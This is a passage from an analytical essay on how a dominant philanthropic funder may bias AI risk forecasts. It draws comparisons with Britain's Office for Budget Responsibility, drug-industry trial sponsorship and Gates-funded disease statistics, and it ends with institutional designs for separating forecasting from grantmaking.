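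In their account, however, the funder also belonged to a newer camp that was less pessimistic than the institute about making AI safe. Its money may therefore have made the field more varied at first and more uniform only later. This also implies that grantees would share some errors even without the grants, which the comparison between correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 was meant to allow for.

A critic of Open Philanthropy's policy grants described an intellectual monoculture in which people felt pressure to check with others before speaking and colleagues criticised action much more readily than inaction. The critic thought Open Philanthropy had steered too many talented people towards testing AI models and towards voluntary company safety policies. The critic also doubted that the Center for AI Safety would have organised its 2023 statement on extinction, which the heads of the leading AI companies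 signed, if its director had been deeply embedded in Open Philanthropy's circle.

That example partly supports the other side. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million in November 2022 and another $4 million in April 2023. The director may have been socially distant from the funder, as the critic says, but its money didn't stop him from doing what the critic thought its culture would have discouraged.

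Muehlhauser's 2024 account is the fullest reply. He said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with the basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such a risk. Its grantees often advocated different, sometimes nearly opposite, policies. Because the organisation was unsure how large the risk was and what would reduce it, it spent most of its AI money on training people and basic research rather than on advocacy for particular measures. He also warned against guessing why it had rejected an application, since it rejected most applications, for many different reasons.

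How far this answers the charge depends on how much of each person's error is shared. If the shared and individual parts of the errors are unrelated, then

r = variance of the shared part / (variance of the shared part + variance of the individual part)

If the two variances are equal, r is 0.5. If grantees disagree so widely that the individual variance is four times the shared variance, r falls to 0.2, and ten grantees count as 3.6 independent opinions instead of 1.8. Muehlhauser is right that disagreement among grantees makes their combined opinion more valuable. But no amount of disagreement removes the error they share. If ten grantees gave estimates ranging from 3% to 60% and the true risk were 0.1%, all ten estimates would be far too high.

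What grantees disagree about also matters. Two grantees who want opposite laws may have started from the same estimate of the danger. Grantees who doubt the danger altogether are better evidence of variety, and a list of how much money they received would be more informative than a count of them. If hundreds of sceptics received 2% of the money, they probably couldn't do nearly as much research as the other grantees.

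On the narrower question of politics, the two sides agreed on some of the facts. Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people in AI governance were left of centre, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them. He also confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre policy advocacy. He thought this did little harm, because other donors had millions of dollars available but too few promising projects to fund. Habryka replied that founders would avoid such projects if they knew the largest donor was unlikely to fund them. We would expect few applicants under either explanation, so we can't tell from the shortage which is right. By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider more of this work.

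In 2024 Open Philanthropy also told the effective altruism community that such heavy reliance on one donor was a "structural risk", especially in its work on global catastrophes. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published shortly before Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, said that other funders could correct the organisation's blind spots. For example, it said that Open Philanthropy had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting some of it.

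The same article said that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from any one source. This limit makes it easier for a grantee to survive a disagreement with a donor, but it does less to diversify opinion if the other donors share the main donor's premises. Most of them came to the field through the same concerns. The *AI safety funder bulletin* observed that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

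### When the funder withdraws

A dominant funder can also change the balance of outside opinion by ending its support. Coefficient Giving's forecasting team planned to give $8–10 million through its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, for projects that would make forecasts more accurate or help AI systems reason well. Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, the organisation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer than planned.

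The notice doesn't give a reason, and there is no evidence that Coefficient Giving closed the fund because it disliked anyone's forecasts. In 2023 it had awarded FRI a $75,000 prize for the XPT, whose results challenged its own beliefs about AI. It may also have thought human forecasters would soon matter less, since the call for proposals predicted that AI systems would match or outperform the best of them.

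Even so, the closure could make future forecasts less independent. A forecasting group that wants Coefficient Giving's money may now have to apply to the AI programme, whose budget depends partly on how large the risk appears. The forecasting team had much less at stake. Coefficient Giving could avoid this by letting staff from another programme decide on such grants.

Groups that find a low risk may also have more trouble replacing a lost grant. The obvious alternatives are other AI safety funders, nearly all of which exist because their donors think the danger is serious. Those donors have more reason to support a group that regularly reports a 10% chance of catastrophe than one that reports 0.1%. If a funder ended both groups' grants on the same day for reasons unrelated to their findings, only the more worried group might still be publishing two years later.

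Withdrawing support can also reduce the number of independent funders. In 2024 Good Ventures left several small areas that had received less than 5% of its annual giving. It also declined to enter a few new ones, including research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, though it reversed that decision in 2025. Habryka said he had largely stopped work on Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to help new donors fund AI safety, because Open Philanthropy had ended its support for all his organisation's work except LessWrong. He conceded that Open Philanthropy could reasonably have expected Tallinn to pay for it. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and said he too wanted more funders.

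Two years later Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, with Moskovitz among the donors. The damage was therefore partly reversible, at least for a well-connected organisation with another rich supporter. A small forecasting group that loses its analysts might not recover. If it survives on other donors' money, its next estimate will be more independent of Coefficient Giving than its last one.

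## What happened elsewhere when forecasting was separated from spending

Many organisations produce or pay for estimates that affect their own spending. Finance ministries forecast the growth that is supposed to fund their budgets, and drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs. The Gates Foundation, which spends heavily on global health, pays for many of the disease statistics that guide such spending. In the first two fields, researchers have measured the bias by comparing these estimates with real outcomes or with independent work.

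### Official budget forecasts

A finance minister who wants to cut taxes without appearing to borrow more can forecast faster growth. Growth brings in tax revenue, so a higher forecast makes the planned deficit smaller on paper. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries with what happened. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so during booms and at longer horizons. A chart that de Rugy, in *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, drew from Frankel's results gives the average error for budget balances:

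| Years ahead | Average over-optimism, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1.5% |

In an economy of Britain's present size, 1.5% of GDP is about £44 billion a year.

Honest forecasters also make bigger errors three years ahead than one year ahead, but their errors should roughly cancel out over many countries and years. The errors in Frankel's data didn't cancel out. One innocent explanation is that they were correlated. The data mostly cover 1999 to 2011, and the 2008 financial crisis made almost everyone's earlier forecasts look too optimistic at the same time.

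The euro countries provide better evidence of a motive, because they had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to Frankel's study, found that most of them forecast that their deficits would fall below 3% even when their current deficits were above it. They did this every year until the crisis of 2010, and some continued even then. Some governments may have sincerely planned cuts and then failed to make them. But the follow-up also found that such a rule made over-optimism worse, as we would expect if an interest distorts forecasts most when a small change in the forecast would alter a decision.

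Chile tried a partial separation. Since 2000, independent panels of experts have estimated the long-run trends that determine whether a deficit counts as temporary or lasting. The panels took over only the assumptions that were most tempting to distort, and left the rest of the budget to the government. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms, and that the government ran surpluses from 2002 to 2007, which let it spend more in the recession that followed. But Chile is one country, and the price of copper, its main export, rose steeply in those years, which would have made almost any forecast of its budget look cautious.

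### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Before 2010, Britain's official forecasts formally belonged to the Chancellor, the finance minister. George Osborne, who became Chancellor in 2010, created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to produce the whole forecast instead. A committee of three runs the OBR with a staff of about 50 civil servants, according to *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (Chote, 2024). Robert Chote was the OBR's first full-time chair and served for ten years.

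The government kept more control than the word "independent" suggests:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Who sits on the OBR's committee | The Chancellor, but a committee of MPs can veto appointments and dismissals |
| Assumptions about the economy | The OBR |
| Tax and spending policies that the forecast assumes | Mostly the government |
| Rules for borrowing and debt | The Treasury |
| The OBR's own budget | The OBR negotiates it with the Treasury |
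| What to do about a bad forecast | The Chancellor |

Osborne told MPs that he included the veto because he wanted no doubt about the OBR's independence, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). But the veto can't force the Treasury to nominate anyone promptly, and after the previous chair resigned in December 2025, the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor. The law also gives the OBR a right to any government information it reasonably needs, which is valuable because its forecasts depend on other people's data.

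Parliament forbids the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to recommend policies or examine alternatives to the government's. Its forecasts must generally assume that ministers will do what they have announced, even when that seems unlikely. For example, British governments have repeatedly said they would raise fuel duty in line with inflation and then not done so. The OBR still has to include the increase in its central forecast, although it also publishes what would happen without it. More recently, it gained a legal right to replace the government's departmental spending plans with figures it finds more realistic.

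The OBR is less independent in its funding, which comes out of the Treasury's own allocation. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, describe this as a source of conflicts of interest and want Parliament to set the OBR's funding separately. The OBR also relies on analysts elsewhere in government. Chote once counted the equivalent of 125 full-time staff in the tax, welfare and other departments who supplied material for its forecasts. He considers this a strength, because those people know the tax and benefit systems best and the OBR still makes the final judgements.

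The Treasury has made at least one clear attempt to influence the wording of an OBR report. Before the Chancellor's statement of December 2014, it asked for changes that went beyond correcting facts. The OBR accepted some of them, without any material effect on the publication, according to Public Finance's *Treasury broke rules of engagement with OBR, say MPs*. The committee's chair said the episode gave "the appearance of a minister trying to lean on the OBR". MPs found that such suggestions seemed routine, though they were confident that Chote could resist them, according to The Independent's *Hands off the OBR, ministers and Treasury officials told*.

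The Treasury also had a less obvious influence through the evidence it chose to submit. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Chote recalled that during each forecast officials brought papers about the economic benefits of policies they were considering. He didn't think that in ten years they had ever brought one about an earlier policy that was working less well than expected. A forecaster who judged every paper fairly could still end up too optimistic, because all the papers supported revisions in the same direction.

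His successor, Richard Hughes, said that the OBR was "overwhelmed" by such initiatives after it became more open in 2022 about how it assessed effects on growth. The OBR responded by ignoring any measure that would change the level of GDP by less than 0.1% after five years, which reduced the number it counted from 19 to six. This was sensible because it removed the reward for submitting many small favourable claims.

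### Whether the forecasts improved

Hughes told MPs that the OBR's forecasts had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's over the first three years, but less accurate in years four and five. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) explains that this comparison comes from a 2023 OBR study, which compared its record with 20 years of Treasury forecasts. The OBR was therefore evaluating its own forecasts, but the law requires it to assess its accuracy every year, and anyone can repeat the calculation because the forecasts and official statistics are public.

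The OBR has underestimated economic growth one year ahead by an average of 0.4 percentage points, according to its 2025 evaluation, quoted by MNI. It has overestimated annual growth five years ahead by an average of 0.7 points, Reuters reported. Britain's official forecasts therefore still show the pattern that Frankel found, with more optimism at longer horizons, even though ministers no longer make them.

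Other forecasters were also too optimistic about the longer term, so political pressure is not the most likely reason for the OBR's optimism. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, blame the OBR's economic model. The Treasury built this model in the 1970s and handed it over in 2010, so the forecasters kept using it after they moved out of the Treasury. When a shock such as a financial crisis permanently lowers productivity growth, the model keeps predicting a return to the old trend. They propose a simpler method that averages over the previous two years, and report that it predicted productivity substantially better than the OBR did from about five quarters ahead. They are promoting their own method, but their explanation fits the record.

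The error was still convenient for ministers. The Institute for Government notes that for many years the OBR was more optimistic than most other forecasters, which made it easier for the Chancellor to announce a tax cut before the last election. The OBR said it did not lower its productivity forecast sooner because it needed time after the pandemic and the energy crisis to judge the underlying trend. That is plausible, and it shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a forecaster's error, even when the forecaster has published dozens of forecasts.

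The comparison with the Treasury is also unfair to the OBR, which has had to deal with a pandemic and an energy crisis. Hughes, who worked at the Treasury in the 2000s, recalled that growth was then always between 2.5% and 2.75% and easy to forecast.

The second problem is that governments change their plans. In March 2024, the OBR forecast borrowing of £87 billion for 2024–25, but the government borrowed £152 billion, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). Part of the £65 billion gap came from spending that the government added that autumn. Hughes said that in recent years departmental spending had accounted for all of the error in borrowing forecasts four and five years ahead.

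Chote saw no reason for the OBR to forecast the economy any better or worse than others who use the same public data. He thought the Treasury's over-optimism before the financial crisis came mainly from less visible judgements, such as how much tax banks would pay. If he is right, independence helps most with assumptions that few outsiders look at, so comparing growth forecasts will miss much of its benefit.

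Other countries have tried weaker forms of this separation. Chote said that 18 of roughly 55 independent fiscal bodies worldwide prepare forecasts, and many of the rest check the government's. He warned that a body that only checks forecasts can find it harder to get information. Of the 35 independent fiscal bodies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Curtice and colleagues count only three that prepare the official forecast, in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands.

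They also report strong evidence that independent fiscal bodies make forecasts more accurate. According to the studies they cite, effective fiscal rules monitored by such a body reduce government borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, which would save Britain £37–55 billion a year at its current level of debt. These figures overstate the effect of independent forecasting because they include the effect of the rules. Countries that adopt both may also have already been more careful with money.

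Recent reviews of the OBR are favourable. In its September 2026 announcement, *Don't shoot the messenger*, the Treasury Committee rejected calls to change the OBR's independence fundamentally. The OBR reported that an external review in 2025 found it had emerged stronger from five difficult years and recommended more steps to protect its independence. Neither could establish what would have happened without the OBR because, as one of its former heads admitted in evidence published by UK Parliament, nobody can run the counterfactual in which the Treasury kept the forecast.

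### Drug trials that manufacturers pay for

Medicine comes closer to providing that counterfactual, because companies and independent funders both pay for trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, reviewed papers that had compared the two groups of trials.

| Outcome | Studies sponsored by the manufacturer, compared with others |
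|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 27% more likely |
| Conclusions favour the product | 34% more likely |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 17% less likely |

The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research* reports the first two figures. It also reports that there was no apparent difference in how the studies reported harms.

Poor methods don't explain the gap. Reviewers normally check whether a trial's researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, hid the assignments, followed patients to the end and reported all planned outcomes. *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* (McAvoy, 2017) reports that the sponsored studies were no worse on these measures. They more often did well on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

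A trial that compares a drug with a weak rival can still pass those checks, because they assess how well the trial was carried out, not whether its question was fair. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) reports that Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, named the framing of questions and the design of studies among the ways sponsors can influence results. She wanted reviewers to treat the source of funding as a separate risk of bias.

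The 27% does not by itself tell a reader how far to discount a sponsored trial. In an invented example, half of all drugs work. Independent trials favour the drug 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so half of them are favourable, and a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 4. Sponsored trials are favourable 27% more often, or 63.5% of the time. There are at least two ways this could happen:

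- Sponsored trials favour 47% of the drugs that don't work, instead of 20%. The likelihood ratio of a favourable result falls to 0.80 / 0.47, or about 1.7.
- Companies pay to test more promising drugs, 72.5% of which work, and their trials are exactly as good as the independent ones. The likelihood ratio is still 4.

The gap between results and conclusions is harder to explain innocently, because testing better drugs would improve a study's results but wouldn't explain why its conclusions don't match them. If 90% of independent studies reach conclusions that match their results, a 17% reduction would mean that about 75% of sponsored studies do. This finding rests on only six papers, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

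The result about study quality is the most relevant to readers of AI forecasts. Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports are careful and explicit, and a reviewer with a checklist would probably rate them highly. The drug studies suggest that a report can earn such a rating and still lean towards its sponsor, but they don't show that the AI reports do.

### Disease estimates that the Gates Foundation pays for

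The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) estimates how many people die or fall ill from hundreds of causes in nearly every country. Governments, charities and journalists use its figures to decide which diseases deserve attention. The Gates Foundation gave $105 million to start it in 2007 and committed another $279 million in 2017. The foundation therefore pays for statistics about many of the diseases it spends money on. This makes IHME the closest of the three cases to Open Philanthropy's, but its researchers work for the University of Washington, not the foundation.

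The institute's director, Christopher Murray, had made a case for separation before the institute existed. In *Monitoring global health*, a 2004 *BMJ* article, Murray, Alan Lopez and Suwit Wibulpolprasert argued that the World Health Organization (WHO) was badly placed to monitor health objectively, because it answers to the governments whose performance it measures and campaigns for the programmes it would have to evaluate. They wanted a new body to do the measuring.

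Critics reply that the new body moved the dependence instead of ending it. Manjari Mahajan's *The IHME in the Shifting Landscape of Global Health Metrics* (2019) examines how an institute with one dominant private donor came to rival the WHO as an authority on health statistics. Governments can at least vote at the WHO, but a poor country that dislikes an IHME estimate has no vote at the university or the foundation. Other critics complain that the models are too complicated for most health ministries to check, and that polished estimates reduce the pressure to collect real data.

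The institute defends itself by saying that it is an independent research centre at a university. It publishes its data sources and much of its computer code, submits its main results to peer-reviewed journals and works with thousands of outside collaborators. This is a good response to the charge of secrecy but a less complete one to concerns about control, because collaborators who supply data or comment on drafts do not decide what the institute studies or who funds it.

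Two of its best-known disputes were over a high estimate of malaria deaths and a low estimate of maternal deaths. In 2012 the institute estimated that malaria had killed 1.24 million people in 2010, nearly twice the WHO's figure of 655,000, largely because it attributed many more deaths among older children and adults to malaria. A higher number suited a foundation that was spending heavily on the disease. But in 2010 the institute had put maternal deaths in 2008 at about 343,000, when the accepted figure was over half a million a year. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, told the *New York Times* that some campaigners had pressed him to delay that paper because they feared good news would weaken their cause. He published it anyway, and later that year the United Nations estimated a similar 358,000 deaths.

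The foundation paid for both studies, so its money didn't stop the institute from publishing a lower number than advocates wanted. Two examples can't establish an average, though, and there is no equivalent here of the Cochrane figures. It is also hard to settle who was right about malaria, because many of the countries with the most malaria register few deaths, and researchers often have to ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms and infer the cause. The WHO is an imperfect check, since the Gates Foundation is one of its largest donors.

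A separate employer solves some of the problems that Open Philanthropy's staff faced. The researchers' managers don't also make the foundation's grants, and a journal editor can publish a result that disappoints the donor. But a separate employer doesn't protect the institute from losing its funding. Murray had already lost the chance to lead a similar institute at Harvard in 2006, when Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, dropped a plan to give $115 million for it.

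### Why the comparison with AI is loose

Budget forecasters soon find out how accurate they were. The OBR published 27 forecasts between June 2010 and March 2023, according to its 2023 study, as quoted in *The OBR* by the campaign group Conservative Way Forward. If 27 forecasts were independent, an unbiased forecaster would err in the government's favour on 19 or more of them only about 2.6% of the time. Real budget forecasts overlap, so 27 of them provide less evidence than 27 independent ones would. With only two long-range AI forecasts, an unbiased forecaster would err on the convenient side both times 25% of the time, and readers may have to wait until 2070 to see which way the forecasts erred.

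Drug trials also take years, but researchers broadly agree on how to run them. If two teams test the same drug on similar patients and only the sponsored team finds a benefit, others can look for what the teams did differently. Forecasters of transformative AI don't agree on a method, and even Cotra and Davidson, who were colleagues, used very different ones. If a funder's team and an independent team gave different dates, their methods could explain the gap as easily as their funding.

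Both differences leave more room for bias in AI forecasts, because outsiders can neither wait for the outcome nor repeat the work in a standard way. But the interests were simpler in the other fields. A Chancellor nearly always benefits from a higher growth forecast and a drug company from a favourable trial, whereas Open Philanthropy had mixed interests. The drug studies are therefore a poor basis for cutting its staff's risk estimates by a fifth or a quarter, since those figures come from people who all stood to gain from the same kind of result.

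## Choose an arrangement that separates forecasting from grantmaking

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility and the Gates-funded health institute both employ their own forecasters, but each gets its money from an organisation with a stake in its figures. A foundation that wants to separate its AI forecasts from its grants has to decide who sets the questions, picks the reviewers, controls publication and can end the funding. The table lists the typical forms of six arrangements, from least to most separate.

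| Arrangement | Sets the questions | Picks the reviewers | Controls publication | Can end the funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure | Funder | Funder | Funder | Funder |
| In-house team with its own reporting line and a fixed budget | Team, after asking grantmakers | Team | Team | Funder's board, when the term ends |
| Commissioned outside forecasts | Mostly the funder | Contractor | Whoever the contract names | Funder, by not hiring the contractor again |
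| Separate institute on multi-year grants | Institute | Institute | Institute | Funder, at renewal |
| Institute with pooled money or an endowment | Institute | Institute | Institute | Several donors together, or nobody |
| International scientific panel | Governments and the panel | Panel | Panel, sometimes after governments comment | Governments |

A funder's interest can enter a forecast through four routes: questions, reviewers, staff incentives and outside opinion. Greater separation between forecasting and grantmaking closes more of these routes, but the answers usually take longer and are less relevant to the funder's decisions.

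| Arrangement | Routes it closes | Cost in speed and relevance | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure | None, though readers can see all four | Almost none | Readers know about a bias but not its size |
| In-house team | Staff incentives and choice of questions, both partly | Small | The board shares the grantmakers' beliefs |
| Commissioned forecasts | Choice of reviewers; staff incentives partly | Months | The funder words the questions, and the contractor wants more work |
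| Institute on multi-year grants | Questions and reviewers; staff incentives until renewal nears | The institute may study something else | Caution in the last year of the grant |
| Pooled or endowed institute | Questions, reviewers and most staff incentives | A large sum up front, and less reason to be useful | The donors all take the same advice |
| International panel | Questions, reviewers and most staff incentives | A year or more, and perhaps no usable number | Governments have interests too |

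None of these arrangements fully closes the last route, because the experts whom any institute or panel consults may come from a field that the funder has largely paid for. Consulting more of them doesn't help much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 international experts, who answered separately, saw a summary of the group's answers and then revised their own. If the correlation between any two experts' errors were 0.2, all 272 would be equivalent to 4.9 independent opinions, and 12 would be equivalent to 3.8. A funder would learn more from a few people whose errors are less likely to be correlated.

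### The case for keeping the research in-house

Disclosure takes so little effort that a funder should adopt it alongside any other arrangement. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* opens with a disclosure that Coefficient Giving is the organisation's primary funder and the author's former employer. The equivalent for a forecast would be a note listing who commented on the drafts, which related reports the funder didn't publish, and which budget the forecast affected.

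Moving the research outside has drawbacks. Staff researchers can tell a grantmaker within days whether a new AI model changes the case for a grant. That speed matters to a funder that, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures' money in 2026, or $19 million a week. Staff also know the funder's internal reasoning, while an outside team might spend six months refining a date for transformative AI when the decision depended on whether a grantee could hire anyone. Schukraft made a similar point in defending in-house judges for the essay contest.

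The funder also has a strong incentive to be right, since it wastes its own money if it's wrong, whereas a consultant gets paid either way. This is a good argument for in-house forecasts about the next year or two, but a much weaker one for in-house estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100, where an error could take decades to show.

It would therefore be a mistake to move all forecasting outside the funder. A sensible division is to keep the working forecasts in-house and have outsiders make the few long-range estimates that determine the size of the whole programme.

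An in-house team can also have less at stake than the grantmakers it advises. Most members of the cause prioritisation team that Open Philanthropy set up in 2023 had been working on global health less than a year earlier. The team compared AI grants with biosecurity grants, and considered regularly surveying senior staff about AI timelines and risk. People with that background could return to global health if AI turned out to matter less. Such a team would be more independent if its head reported to the board instead of to anyone who runs a grant programme, and if the board fixed its budget for several years.

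### A commissioned debate between sceptics and the worried

Open Philanthropy paid for one of the most careful outside exercises on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes its design and results.

The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The institute expected the eleven people in the concerned group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. "Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

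The two groups debated online for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Each had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for "cruxes", the near-term questions whose answers would most change their estimates. The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. They made quick forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour on each of four.

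| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.5.

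Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%, while people working on AI safety who lowered their estimates would have to give up the belief that they may be among the most important people in history. But failing to agree is also common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of the participating scholars it surveyed clearly said that beliefs had changed, while 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

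The choice of question affected the gap between the two groups more than the eight weeks of discussion did. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Whoever sets the deadline and defines the outcomes can therefore make the same 22 people appear to agree or disagree.

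Open Philanthropy could have influenced the project in several ways besides funding it. Its staff recommended people for the concerned group, though the institute then searched more widely. They also recommended reading for the sceptics, who read Karnofsky's series on the most important century to prepare. An expert from Open Philanthropy answered the sceptics' questions, and Karnofsky and Beckstead commented on the report.

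The sceptics hardly changed their forecasts, so the funder got no convenient result from them. The concerned group's 20% is less reassuring, because a funder that helps to choose the worried experts also influences how high their estimate is. The Forecasting Research Institute disclosed these connections, and its *adversarial-collab* files let outsiders rerun the analysis with each participant's forecasts under an alias. Because the institute recruited people for their disagreement, neither group's estimate shows what experts in general believe.

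As with Carlsmith's reviewers, the combined estimate depends on how the individual estimates are combined. The median of all 22 final estimates was 2.2%, while the mean was 12%. The median fell between the two groups because every sceptic finished at or below 2% and everyone in the concerned group finished at or above 2.4%.

### Forethought and what independence would cost

Forethought continues much of the worldview team's research outside the funder. It has studied how fast AI could improve itself and how a small group might use AI to seize power, and it published more than 20 papers in its first year. Forethought's *Donate* lists the former team among the organization's inspirations. It also quotes Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, who calls Forethought "basically a spiritual successor" to that team and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

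Working for an employer separate from the funder has given Forethought's researchers some freedom over topics. Forethought argues that most earlier work concentrated on AI systems with the wrong goals, and that other dangers now deserve more attention. But a Forethought report that found AI much less important than expected would weaken its case for funding. An institute that forecasts many subjects would risk less funding by reaching that conclusion.

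Forethought also relies partly on Coefficient Giving's recommendation to raise money, so Coefficient Giving could hurt it by withdrawing that recommendation. In *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought reported having enough money to last until mid-December 2026 on a baseline budget of $4.1 million a year, and asked for $3.9 million to expand and keep going until June 2027. It said that Coefficient Giving and Longview, another grantmaker, had evaluated and endorsed it and were recommending it to donors in their networks.

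Smaller donors can't easily replace that endorsement. Manifund lists grants to Forethought of $50,000, $10,000 and $5,000 from three people who award money through its platform. Together, these grants would pay for about six days of the baseline budget.

Other apparent endorsements can also lead back to the same funder. Forethought says its research was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' new ranking of the world's problems, and Coefficient Giving is the primary funder of 80,000 Hours. The ranking, Coefficient Giving's recommendation and a testimonial from Carlsmith are less independent reasons to trust Forethought's work than a donor might assume.

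An endowment would loosen these ties. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, an institute of Forethought's size needs

$4.1 million / 0.04 = $102.5 million

That is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI from Good Ventures' money in 2026. A five-year grant would cost only $20.5 million, but the institute's staff would be worrying about renewal by the fourth year. The endowment would make the institute more independent, though its trustees would have to find another way to close it if it stopped being useful.

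Pooling money is cheaper for each donor. If five donors pay equal shares and one leaves after an unwelcome forecast, the institute loses a fifth of its income. *ea as a moloch nobody chose* names the Hewlett, MacArthur, Sloan and Templeton foundations among the philanthropies that have begun to fund AI safety and governance. These foundations would make better partners than donors who already rely on Coefficient Giving's advice.

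An international panel would be more independent, because no foundation could close it. The nearest existing example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Forethought describes as an assessment by more than 100 representatives of 33 countries and intergovernmental bodies. Forethought also says that its own researchers have contributed to the report, so some overlap with the funder's circle remains. Such a panel can help check the evidence behind a forecast, but it has no reason to answer one foundation's budget question on that foundation's timetable.

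### What reformers have proposed

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) calls for researchers to separate the study of how humanity might go extinct from the ethics of extinction. Under the field's most influential definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. A forecaster who accepts that definition will give a higher probability of existential catastrophe than one who counts only extinction, even if they agree on how likely each outcome is. The paper also calls for more varied methods and democratic oversight of policy recommendations.

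A funder could separate facts from values by having outside forecasters estimate how likely various outcomes are, then stating how bad it considers each one. Public deliberation seems better suited to judging how bad outcomes are than to estimating their likelihood. Members of the public have as good a claim as anyone to say how much future generations matter, but their estimates of AI risk changed enormously when the Forecasting Research Institute reworded its question.

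The paper also illustrates how hard it is to criticise a dominant funder from within its field. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Other critics have alleged that senior people in the field tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders. This allegation does not concern any action by Open Philanthropy.

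Cremer later drew up a list of changes, *EA Structural Reforms*, with Kemp's input. She was fairly sure that effective altruist organisations should report conflicts of interest in detail and halve their reliance on the movement's own funders within five years. She was less sure about a "counter foundation" that would investigate the movement and other philanthropies and have a guaranteed minimum income proportional to other grants.

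If that minimum were 0.5% of a $1 billion AI programme, the critics would get $5 million a year, slightly more than Forethought's baseline budget. But they would halve their own income if they persuaded the funder to halve the programme. A fixed sum would avoid this.

*Doing EA Better*, a long 2023 essay by anonymous members of the movement, adopted many of Cremer's ideas and added others:

- An organisation that commissions research should publicly state beforehand how it would respond to each possible conclusion.
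- It should use a structured survey of experts for its most important questions.
- Large funders, including Open Philanthropy, should split into smaller independent bodies within three years.
- Funders should not hire people who received their grants in roughly the past five years, and their staff should wait as long before joining a grantee.

Stating the response in advance is the most useful of these for forecasting, and it takes almost no effort. Breaking up the funder is more drastic and might achieve less, because several small funders with the same donors and similar staff would make many of the same errors. The waiting period would not have covered Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, which is an AI company rather than a grantee.

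A 2023 project tried to identify the most promising organizational reforms in EA. One of its three leaders worked at Open Philanthropy, as Wise (2023) disclosed in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*. *Moving toward more concrete proposals for reform* argues that work on power, governance and transparency especially needs outside funding, because people have an obvious conflict of interest when deciding whether to give up power. The insider probably made the project's advice more practical, but it was odd to have them help choose reforms that might constrain their employer.

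A newer critique, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but criticized the lack of any mechanism to prevent such influence. That criticism is fairer about the forecasts than about the grants, which the conflict-of-interest policy does cover.

### A design for a five-year budget

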